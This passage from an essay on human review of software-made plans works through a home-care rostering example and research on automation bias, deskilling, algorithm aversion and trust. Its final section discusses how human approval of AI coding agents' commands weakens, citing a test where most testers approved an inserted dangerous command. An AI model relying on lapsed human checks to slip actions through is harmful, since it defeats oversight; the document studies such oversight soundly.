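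*Fulfillment of the Work Games (2025)*, a study of warehouse workers under algorithmic management, shows how much staff can depend on managers' discretion. Workers thought managers could strengthen or weaken the algorithm's effect on them, depending on how managers handled gaps between the data and the circumstances. A lenient manager can protect someone from an unfair measurement. But the workers also experienced managers as the only source of unpredictability, so fair treatment depended on who was in charge.

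Tschiatschek and colleagues accept part of this reply. They doubt that people can fully express their most fundamental values, and they call choosing an algorithm from above technocratic. They want organisations to explain their aims to decision-makers, set clear limits on what they may change, and look into why someone often overrides the system. Such a review should be able to lead to a change in the objective function as well as an instruction to the planner.

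### How one edit can break the rest of a roster

Even a planner with good information and the right aims can damage a plan by editing it. Suppose Mrs Berg has been afraid of strangers since a burglary, and the coordinator wants her usual carer, Eva, to visit her at nine. The solver has given that visit to Amir, so the coordinator swaps it with Eva's visit to Mr Falk, another of her regular clients. Each visit lasts 30 minutes.

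| Carer | Computed roster | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 9:00 Mr Falk; 10:00 Mrs Dahl | 9:00 Mrs Berg; 10:00 Mrs Dahl |
| Amir | 9:00 Mrs Berg; 9:45 Mr Holm | 9:05 Mr Falk; 10:05 Mr Holm |

Mr Falk doesn't mind waiting five minutes, but the delay means that Amir reaches Mr Holm, who lives half an hour away, at 10:05. Mr Holm's visit has to start by 10:00. The coordinator could give it to Eva, who can be there at 9:45, but that would make Mrs Dahl's visit late instead. Mrs Dahl needs her wound dressed by 10:15, and Eva wouldn't arrive until 10:30. Amir can't take over that visit because he isn't qualified to dress wounds.

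Edits can also restrict later plans. At Zara, two groups of products that reached the same price had to be priced together for the rest of the sale. A manager who cut one group's price to match another's could therefore no longer price the two separately. At Zalando, prices across the whole range fell very slightly after the managers' discounts were blocked. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm was balancing the overall price level, which would mean that a decision about some products affected the prices of others.

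The coordinator could run the solver again to repair the roster, but it may undo her swap. The computed roster gives Mrs Berg someone other than her usual carer, and after the swap Mr Falk is the one without his usual carer. The swap leaves the number of carer changes the same but adds driving time, so the original roster has the better score. The solver has no data about the burglary, so it will probably send Amir to Mrs Berg again.

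To prevent this, she has to lock the right part of her change. If she locks only the carer, the solver may send Eva at eleven, after Mrs Berg's daughter has left. If she locks both the carer and the time, the solver can look for a solution among the other three carers, perhaps by giving one of them Mr Falk's visit. If she also locks Amir's visit to Mr Falk, she rules out that solution.

A penalty for undoing the planner's changes, like the one in the sales territory tool, would give the solver more freedom than locking them, but someone has to set its weight. If the weight is too low, the next run undoes the swap, and if it is very high, the penalty works like a lock.

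A lock can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. If Mrs Berg has recovered from the burglary but her visit is still fixed at nine with Eva, a change meant for a few days restricts every later roster, and the coordinator who made it may be the only person who knows why it is there.

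## Can staff without subject knowledge check a plan?

Suppose the coordinator leaves and the service hires a former hotel reception manager who is good with schedules but has never worked in care. He checks a roster that schedules a client's mealtime insulin for 7:30 and a visit to make her breakfast for 9:30. He approves it because both visits fall within their permitted times. A nurse would see that two hours without food after this injection could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

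### Three kinds of knowledge

A reviewer can catch a fault by knowing the subject, the local situation or the system.

| Knowledge | Where people get it | Faults it can reveal in a roster |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: what good care requires | Training and work as a nurse or carer | Insulin long before breakfast; a shower straight after a fresh wound dressing |
| Local situation: these clients, carers and places | Visits, phone calls, time in the job | A broken lift at Mill Court; a daughter who can only be there at nine |
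| System: how the software makes plans | Training on the software and experience with it | A parking allowance still at zero; an old lock; a rule that never reached the solver |

None of these can replace the others. The new coordinator will probably get to know the clients within a few months, and he could learn the default values in a short course, but he would not learn about the insulin from either.

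Some faults call for both subject knowledge and knowledge of the system. If a client comes home after a hip operation and still has a 30-minute morning visit, a nurse can tell that this is too short. Someone who knows the system can tell that the figure is an average from before the operation and will stay in place until an administrator changes it. Without that information, the nurse would have to correct the visit by hand every evening.

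Software is quickest to find the faults that take no special knowledge to spot, such as a visit without a carer. To find most of the remaining faults, a person needs information the software doesn't have.

### When a review pays

Reviewers can prevent losses by catching faults, but they can also cause losses by changing plans that were fine. Let *p* be the share of plans that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty plans that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly changes. Let *L* be the loss from a fault and *c* the loss from a wrong change. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review helps if

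*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 plans, 100 of them faulty, with *L* = 10 and *c* = 2. All the figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Loss prevented | Sound plans wrongly changed | Loss caused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly changes 5% | 60 | 600 | 45 | 90 | +510 |
| Catches 20%, wrongly changes 20% | 20 | 200 | 180 | 360 | −160 |
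| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, *d* has to be more than 1.8 times *f*. The careful reviewer gains about half a unit per plan, so the review is not worthwhile if the time spent on each plan costs more than that. The person who approves everything doesn't make the plans worse, but the service still pays for their time.

Even a poor review can be worthwhile when faults cause larger losses. If *L* were 100, the reviewer who catches only 20% of faults would produce a net gain of 1,640. But the formula uses one average loss for all faults, and a reviewer without nursing knowledge may catch minor faults and miss serious ones, such as the insulin fault. If each of the 20 faults he catches would have caused a loss of only 2, his review prevents a loss of 40 but causes a loss of 360.

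### Who is misled by wrong advice?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether knowledge raises *d*, because researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

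| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software gave wrong advice, experience more than doubled the share of mammograms rated correctly, but the most experienced readers still got more than half wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to daily practice, because the study's software was wrong far more often than real products are and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

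Two other studies also found that wrong AI advice misled less experienced people more. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested invented advice on ear infections. The advice misled medical students most, and its effect shrank at each higher level of experience. On balance, it did not mislead clinicians with 11 or more years of practice.

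The people most at risk can also gain the most from AI help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, cites research in which the most junior readers improved most when they used AI. A good solver may help a new coordinator greatly on most evenings but pose a serious risk on a few.

Part of the difference between novices and experts may come from how researchers recruit novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the studies that found it used paid online participants, who had no stake in tasks like predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own work. These specialists knew more and had more reason to care about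 the answer, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

Specialists can also miss problems that the software fails to flag. Sánchez reports a small study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, even though the AI had given them no wrong answer to reject. A roster screen that shows conflicts in red could have a similar effect, because a coordinator who sees no red may stop checking for conflicts.

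Greater knowledge can raise *f* as well as *d*. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts discounted even advice that was better than their own judgement, and experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. In the ear infection study, by contrast, the most experienced clinicians were also the least likely to stick to their own mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A service that counts only the faults its reviewers miss would overlook this more common error.

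### Knowing more than the software

The broadest earlier benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

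People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to identify fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

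People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The type of participant made no significant difference on average, so a professional title seems to be a poor guide. A better guide is whether the person has more knowledge of the specific task than is built into the software. However, the results varied widely, and most experiments involved choosing between fixed options, which is simpler than judging 30 connected visits.

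A coordinator may be better than the solver at one part of a roster and worse at another. The new coordinator soon knows more than the solver about the lift at Mill Court, but he will never be better at searching through combinations of carers. Vaccaro and colleagues think many experiments would have had better results if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to show whether this helps.

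Later trials show how much the task matters. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians complex written cases, and half of the physicians could use the language model GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians knew their subject well but hardly benefited from a model that outscored them. Language models have improved greatly since then, so software probably outperforms its reviewers more often now.

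In bowel and breast screening, by contrast, randomised trials found that clinicians detected more with AI than without it. Sánchez suggests that the difference may come from how much effort checking takes. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on an image, but has to redo much of the reasoning to check a diagnosis written in fluent prose. The trials did not test this hypothesis, but it fits rosters well. Staff can check "Amir arrives at 10:05, and the visit must start by 10:00" in seconds, but they can't check "this is tomorrow's best roster" by looking at any one line.

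### What explanations can and cannot add

An explanation might make checking easier. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this with 200 people who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or psychologist. A model's answer appeared above each text. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong, and measured each one's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI.

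On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted the wrong answer less often. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and may have reversed on the hardest ones. People with the AI did worse on these 14 biographies than people without it, whether or not they saw highlights. Among the 91 who answered a later survey, ratings of how much they had thought about the AI's answer hardly varied with difficulty, so they seem not to have noticed that it influenced them more on harder biographies.

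Zhang and colleagues infer that people need some idea of the answer before they can use an explanation to check it. They tested lay participants on one task with one kind of explanation, and decision difficulty is not the same as lack of knowledge. But they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations of this kind improved people's reliance on AI in a task they knew more about, but not in one they knew less about.

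*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) seems to contradict this, because its explanations helped in the hard task but not in the easier ones. The tasks were mazes, and the harder mazes had more turns but still only one solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone willing to make the effort could find it, so an explanation that saves effort helps there. In the biographies, the difficulty was choosing between plausible answers, which more effort would not have resolved.

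A roster contains both kinds of difficulty. The new coordinator can follow the arithmetic as well as any nurse if the software shows that Amir leaves Mr Falk at 9:35 and needs 30 minutes to reach Mr Holm. But if the software explains that the breakfast visit is at 9:30 because this saves 12 minutes of driving, the explanation is true, but the coordinator still doesn't know that the time is dangerous.

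Examples might help the coordinator more than reasons. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations listing the influential features made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. With explanations that showed similar past cases, people and AI together did better than either alone. A roster tool could show the same client's visits over the past month. If breakfast had always followed the insulin within half an hour, the coordinator could notice that the new roster changed this and ask a nurse. This would work only if the earlier rosters were sound.

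### How people lose the skill that checking needs

Even a reviewer who starts with the right knowledge may lose it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that supervisors need. Operators no longer do the routine work that maintained their skills, but they must still monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong, in unusual situations that demand more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

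Nineteen endoscopists at four centres in Poland recently began to use software that marks possible adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, during bowel examinations. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that all of them had done at least 2,000 such examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

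The study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts this result with a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. The Polish figures are therefore an early warning, and three months is too short to show whether a loss would last.

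Office work is a closer parallel to rostering. Scientific American describes accountants who had used automated software without AI for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The same article reports a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz on what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on finding errors. The new coordinator has never planned a roster by hand, and so is more like the engineers who failed to acquire a skill while using the assistant than the accountants who lost one.

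Bainbridge's argument applies more to some of the three kinds of knowledge than to others. Making rosters by hand teaches someone how long journeys take and which carers can cover for each other, but it doesn't teach nursing. A former nurse who has spent ten years in the office may lose her subject knowledge because she no longer visits clients, however the service makes its rosters.

Checking can also get worse while skill stays the same. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people classified 50 biographies with AI help. As they went on, they agreed with the AI more often, accepted more of its wrong answers and spent less time on each decision. The same happened in a group that classified only five biographies at a time, with breaks of at least an hour in between. A value of *d* measured in a reviewer's first week may therefore be too high for the sixth month.

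### The case for leaving reliable software alone

Some researchers who study control rooms disagree with Bainbridge's followers. They argue that once automation is reliable enough, people who second-guess it mainly add delays and errors. The formula supports this argument under certain conditions. If only 10 of 1,000 plans are faulty, the careful reviewer from the earlier example prevents a loss of 60 but causes a loss of 99. With *L* at 10 and *c* at 2, that reviewer does more harm than good whenever fewer than about 1.6% of plans are faulty. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses where AI outperformed people, which is consistent with this argument.

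The argument first assumes that somebody has measured how reliable the software is. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers then studied 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the model was wrong overall. A coordinator who approves one roster a day likewise cannot tell how often the planning software is wrong.

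It also assumes that rare faults don't cause very large losses. With *L* at 100, the careful reviewer gains 501 even when only 1% of plans are faulty. It further assumes that people keep changing sound plans at the same rate. If the reviewer changed plans only for a definite reason, such as a phone call about a broken lift, and *f* fell from 5% to 0.5%, the loss from wrong changes would drop from 99 to about 10.

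### Training, practice and a second specialist

There is little sign that training in how AI works, the easiest remedy to offer, is enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

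The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For the new coordinator, this could mean an hour on what the solver cannot take into account, with real examples of rosters that went wrong. The service could also teach him some subject knowledge, such as the rule about insulin and breakfast. But once somebody has stated a rule that clearly, the administrator can usually enter it as a hard constraint, which applies every evening and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The reviewer is still needed for the knowledge that nobody has managed to write down, and this takes years to learn.

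Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. A coordinator could plan one district by hand every other week and compare the result with the solver's. For a little daily practice, the coordinator could also place a few difficult visits before opening the computed roster. Both ideas are plausible, but Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skill.

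A second reviewer helps only if they catch faults the first one misses. Suppose two people each catch 60% of faults and wrongly change 5% of sound plans, independently of each other. Together they catch 84 of the 100 faults in the earlier example, and the net gain rises from 510 to about 665, but the reviewing time doubles. If the second person also comes from a hotel reception, both will miss the insulin fault. They also won't be independent if one sees that the other has already approved the roster. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

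Specialists' time is also scarce, and a full second review may not be the best use of it. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading work by 44%.

Another way for home care to save time is to send a nurse only the visits that need nursing knowledge. The new coordinator shouldn't have to choose them, because he would have missed the insulin visit. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025), in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, cite research in which people and AI together outperformed either alone only when the AI decided who should handle each case, since people often misjudged what the AI could do. In a roster, a fixed rule could make this decision, with the software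 sending the nurse every visit that involves injections, wounds or a client just home from hospital, along with the visits before and after it. With perhaps eight such visits a day, she could check them in ten minutes, while the coordinator checks practical details such as whether the lift at Mill Court is working.

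## What do distrust and excessive trust do to the last decision?

Distrust and excessive trust can both keep a coordinator from judging the plan on the screen. A coordinator with nursing experience would recognise the badly timed insulin visit, but only if she reads the roster. If she has learned from hundreds of good rosters that reading them is a waste of time, she will approve this one too. Her colleague in the next district had one bad week with the software last winter and has planned everything by hand since, even on days when the computed roster was better than his own.

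### Trust that fits the task in hand

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as the willingness to rely on an automated system. Trust is calibrated when this willingness matches how reliable the system is for the task.

An overall success rate is a poor guide to how closely a coordinator should check each day's roster. Suppose a service's rosters need no correction on 76 of 80 ordinary days (95%), but on only 12 of the 20 days when several clients come home from hospital (60%). The overall rate is 88%. A coordinator who relies on that figure every day will check too much on ordinary days and too little on discharge days. A course that only raised her trust in the software would lead her to check even less on discharge days.

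The person making the final decision also has to judge her own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) finds that people who overrate their own competence may fail to rely on AI when they should. It also cites research in which people valued algorithmic advice less after seeing a series of individual results instead of one average. A series shows every error, so it could help people calibrate their trust, or it could make them trust the advice too little if they have no similar record of their own errors.

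Distrust and excessive trust both tend to last because they cut off the experience that could correct them. If 95% of ordinary rosters are sound, a coordinator who checks five in a row will find nothing wrong about three times out of four. Once she stops checking, she learns of a fault only when someone complains. Her colleague never uses the computed roster, so he never finds out how well it would have worked.

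### How distrust moves the decision out of sight

Distrust may go unrecorded when a coordinator works around the system instead of overriding its plan. Suppose she thinks the routes are too tight and enters 40 minutes for every 30-minute visit. With six visits per carer, this adds an hour of nonexistent work to each carer's day. The solver may then be unable to cover all the visits with five carers, or it may move a client to a worse time. She accepts the resulting roster unchanged, so her distrust looks like trust in the log. If the supplier later estimates visit lengths from the planned times, her false figures will become the new defaults.

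She might instead approve the official roster at five o'clock and send the carers a different one from a private spreadsheet. She still makes the decision, but the software no longer checks her plan against the hard constraints, and her manager is reviewing a roster that nobody follows.

This kind of distrust may be justified. If the travel allowance is still zero, longer visits are a sensible but clumsy correction, and the service should fix the allowance before trying to change her attitude.

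Hidden workarounds are hard to count, and surveys mostly measure whether people openly avoid using algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites one survey of 240 firms, many of which used no algorithms for forecasting, and another of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% of whom used them for clinical predictions. The firms that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors, though they may have differed in other ways too.

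One cause is algorithm aversion. In five experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after both made the same mistake. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review that adds other causes, including false expectations, a lack of incentives and the feeling of having no control.

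Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, cites experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had forecasting experience. Both conditions apply to an experienced coordinator comparing the solver's roster with the one she would have made.

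### What a small amount of control changed

If people avoid algorithms partly because they can't correct them, being allowed to make corrections should make people more willing to use them. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate the percentile ranks of real high school students on a maths test. Participants received the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they knew that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

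Before making 20 estimates, most participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's figures or only on their own. How much they could change the model's figures, if they chose them, was randomly assigned.

| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's estimates | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
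| 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

The last three figures did not differ significantly. On average, people who chose the model adjusted its estimates less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the estimates by 5.0, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

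The laboratory study also had a group that saw all the model's estimates and could use them as they liked. This group and the groups that could make limited changes all made smaller errors than people who could not change the model's estimates. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the difference to how many people used the model, since those who could not change its estimates were no worse at forecasting.

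In an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey describe a further experiment, with 818 people, on whether people rely on a model after seeing it make mistakes. Participants made two rounds of ten estimates. In the first, half had to use the model's figures unchanged, a quarter could adjust each figure by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change the figures freely. Everyone then learned how well they had done and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to change the figures, 30% chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

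In the second round, people who made limited adjustments to the model's figures were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for people who left the figures unchanged. People who changed the figures freely were off by 20.3, and people who ignored the model by 24.5. Participants chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in care or skill. But whether they were offered limited or free adjustments was assigned at random, and those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors.

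People can become more willing to use a model without making more accurate forecasts. In another experiment in the draft, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers. Letting people change any 10 of the 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but this group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't change any. Some had made large changes that undid the benefit of using the model.

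### Does a little control only pacify people?

The limit of 2 percentiles gave people very little power to change the model's estimate. If the model put a student at the 40th percentile and a participant was certain that she belonged at the 75th, he could raise her only to the 42nd. Yet almost as many people chose this option as chose a limit of 10 percentiles.

An organisation that wants staff to accept its software could take advantage of this by letting the coordinator move any visit by five minutes but not change the carer. She might feel responsible for the roster and defend it to clients, even though she couldn't send Eva to Mrs Berg. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) attributes the appeal of adjustable predictions partly to a sense of ownership and to "perceived error correction". People can think they are correcting errors even when their changes make no real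 difference.

Control may also make people less responsive to bad results. In the experiment with two rounds, only the people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning how they had done, even though their forecasts had been more accurate than those of people who could change them freely. The greater tolerance among people with control is welcome to someone introducing new software, but it is a problem for calibration, because trust ought to fall when results are poor.

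Still, participants did better with the option than without it, and earned larger bonuses. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often made the model's forecasts worse, but consider this a small drawback compared with people ignoring the model. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, the researchers describe schools that could depart from a model's advice as much as they wished. The schools were sceptical at first but came to use the model practically unchanged.

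This is a good reply if the aim is accuracy and the software has all the relevant information. The participants had no information about the students that the model lacked, so accuracy improved mainly because they had less influence on the result. A coordinator has the last decision partly because she may know about a broken lift or a burglary that isn't in the software's data. When she does, the size of the change she is allowed to make matters a great deal. The draft includes this exception, which fits the field studies in which large, well-informed overrides helped most. Allowing a five-minute adjustment may be a reasonable way to make software more tolerable, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a safeguard against bad rosters.

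### Control over how the model works

People could also have a say in how the software reaches its answer. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, call this "process control" and use "outcome control" for the power to change or appeal a prediction. They repeated an earlier study of outcome control with online participants and added conditions in which people could choose the algorithm for training the model, choose which input factors it used, or have both process and outcome control.

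In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng, 2023), people were less averse to a model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could choose its inputs. Controlling both the process and the outcome reduced aversion no more than controlling one of them. The paper reports that these results only partly confirmed earlier findings on outcome control, and discusses the difficulty of reproducing such studies with online participants. A separate experiment, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, did reproduce the effect of outcome control, even when people could change the result by only a few per cent.

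A coordinator knows far more about a planning system's inputs, such as which visits always overrun, than about training algorithms. If Cheng and Chouldechova's result carries over to planning systems, letting her choose the inputs may do little to make her more willing to use the software. Letting her choose the training algorithm may do more, even though she can hardly assess that choice. How much people like a form of control is therefore weak evidence of how much influence it gives them.

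Professional forecasters may be in a better position. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites studies in which letting people choose the model and its parameters raised their satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. They didn't always choose the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst ones.

### Trust in plans from a language model

The forecasting experiments concerned single numbers, whereas Chen and colleagues studied trust in complete plans. They used a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Thirty people judged plans from a conventional solver, which was always right, and from three versions of a language model, GPT-4o. They set the language model's success rate at 50%, so the study can't show how reliable such models are. Current models are also much stronger.

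Each participant judged two plans from each source and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Source of the plans | Correct judgements out of 2 | Trust before feedback, explanation or revision | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from the plain version | No significant difference from the plain version |
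| Language model with revision | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

Encouragingly, participants' trust matched how correct the plans were. They trusted the solver much more than the language model, even before they learned whether its plans were right.

Explanations significantly improved people's judgements without raising their trust. However, each explanation told participants whether the plan was right or wrong, and why, before they accepted or rejected it. With the plain version, they decided before receiving this feedback. The result therefore shows that people can use a reliable verdict on a plan, but not that a language model's own account of its reasoning would help them find a mistake.

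In the version with revision, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line onwards. Participants' trust tended to rise and their judgements tended to become less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan, although the same model wrote the revision and could make the same kind of mistake. The study had 30 participants, so the result is only a warning sign, but it resembles the forecasting results because choosing between two lines also gives people very little control.

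### When the plan is for a real patient

Trust can also change when decisions have real consequences. McIntosh and colleagues (2021) tested radiotherapy planning software at a cancer centre in Toronto. For each of 100 prostate cancer cases, doctors compared a machine-learned plan with one made by a person, without knowing which was which. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, 50 cases were part of a simulation based on past patients and 50 were part of actual care.

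Doctors found the machine-learned plans acceptable almost as often in actual care (86%) as in the simulation (92%), according to Bassett (2021) in *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?*. But they chose the machine-learned plan over the human one in only 61% of cases in actual care, down from 83% in the simulation (p = 0.02), as Hospital Healthcare reports. The hospital's own account, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, links this drop to the fact that the chosen plan would now be used to treat the patient.

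The doctors did not know which plan came from the machine, though some may have recognised its style, so distrust of machines is not an obvious explanation. They may have looked more carefully, or considered things about a living patient that had not mattered in a simulation. The two sets of patients also differed, and McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the fall.

It is also unclear which set of choices was better. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes the machine-learned plans as superior on the measured criteria, and the software cut the median planning time from 118 hours to 47. If those criteria covered everything that matters, the doctors turned down better plans for real patients; if not, the simulation made the software look better than it was. In either case, a home care service can't assume that coordinators will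 choose the software's rosters as often for real carers and clients as they did in a pilot.

Acceptance also depends on the reviewer. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, radiation oncologists considered 90–95% of the AI plans acceptable, but two almost never preferred the AI plan to the manual one, while two others often did. The study attributes this to personal preferences and calls for more education and common guidelines. Some of the disagreement may be about how to weigh one organ's exposure against another's, which calibrating trust would not resolve.

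*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script*, a study of head and neck cancer, found that automatic plans gave healthy organs less radiation, both in the first tests and in daily use with 1,000 consecutive patients. A record like this gives doctors a sounder basis for trust than their impressions of the last few plans.

### What approval rates for AI agents reveal

Organisations often describe human control as a right to decide. In March 2026, the German army chief said that AI would only advise and that decisions "will always remain with the human, with the soldier", according to The Star's *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (2026). He also wanted to get a system running quickly. Such a promise establishes who approves a plan, but not how carefully they review it.

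The best figures on how people use this right come from AI coding agents, many of which ask for permission before running each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, and it means little unless someone knows how many commands should have been stopped. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer stops only those 10 and approves 99%. A reviewer who rejects 30 harmless commands and misses all 10 dangerous ones approves 97%, and so looks stricter.

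Anthropic measured this missing number in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check. Still, the fall during a session matches reports from software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

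Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This shows that they engage with plans, while the figure for single commands is weaker evidence that they engage with those. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work as a whole, so users may more easily see when a plan isn't what they want. But users can also reject a plan because of taste or a change of mind, and the figure doesn't show how many approved plans were faulty.

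This is a reason not to make a coordinator confirm every line of a roster. At thirty confirmations a day, the coordinator would make 7,500 in a year of 250 working days, nearly all for harmless visits.

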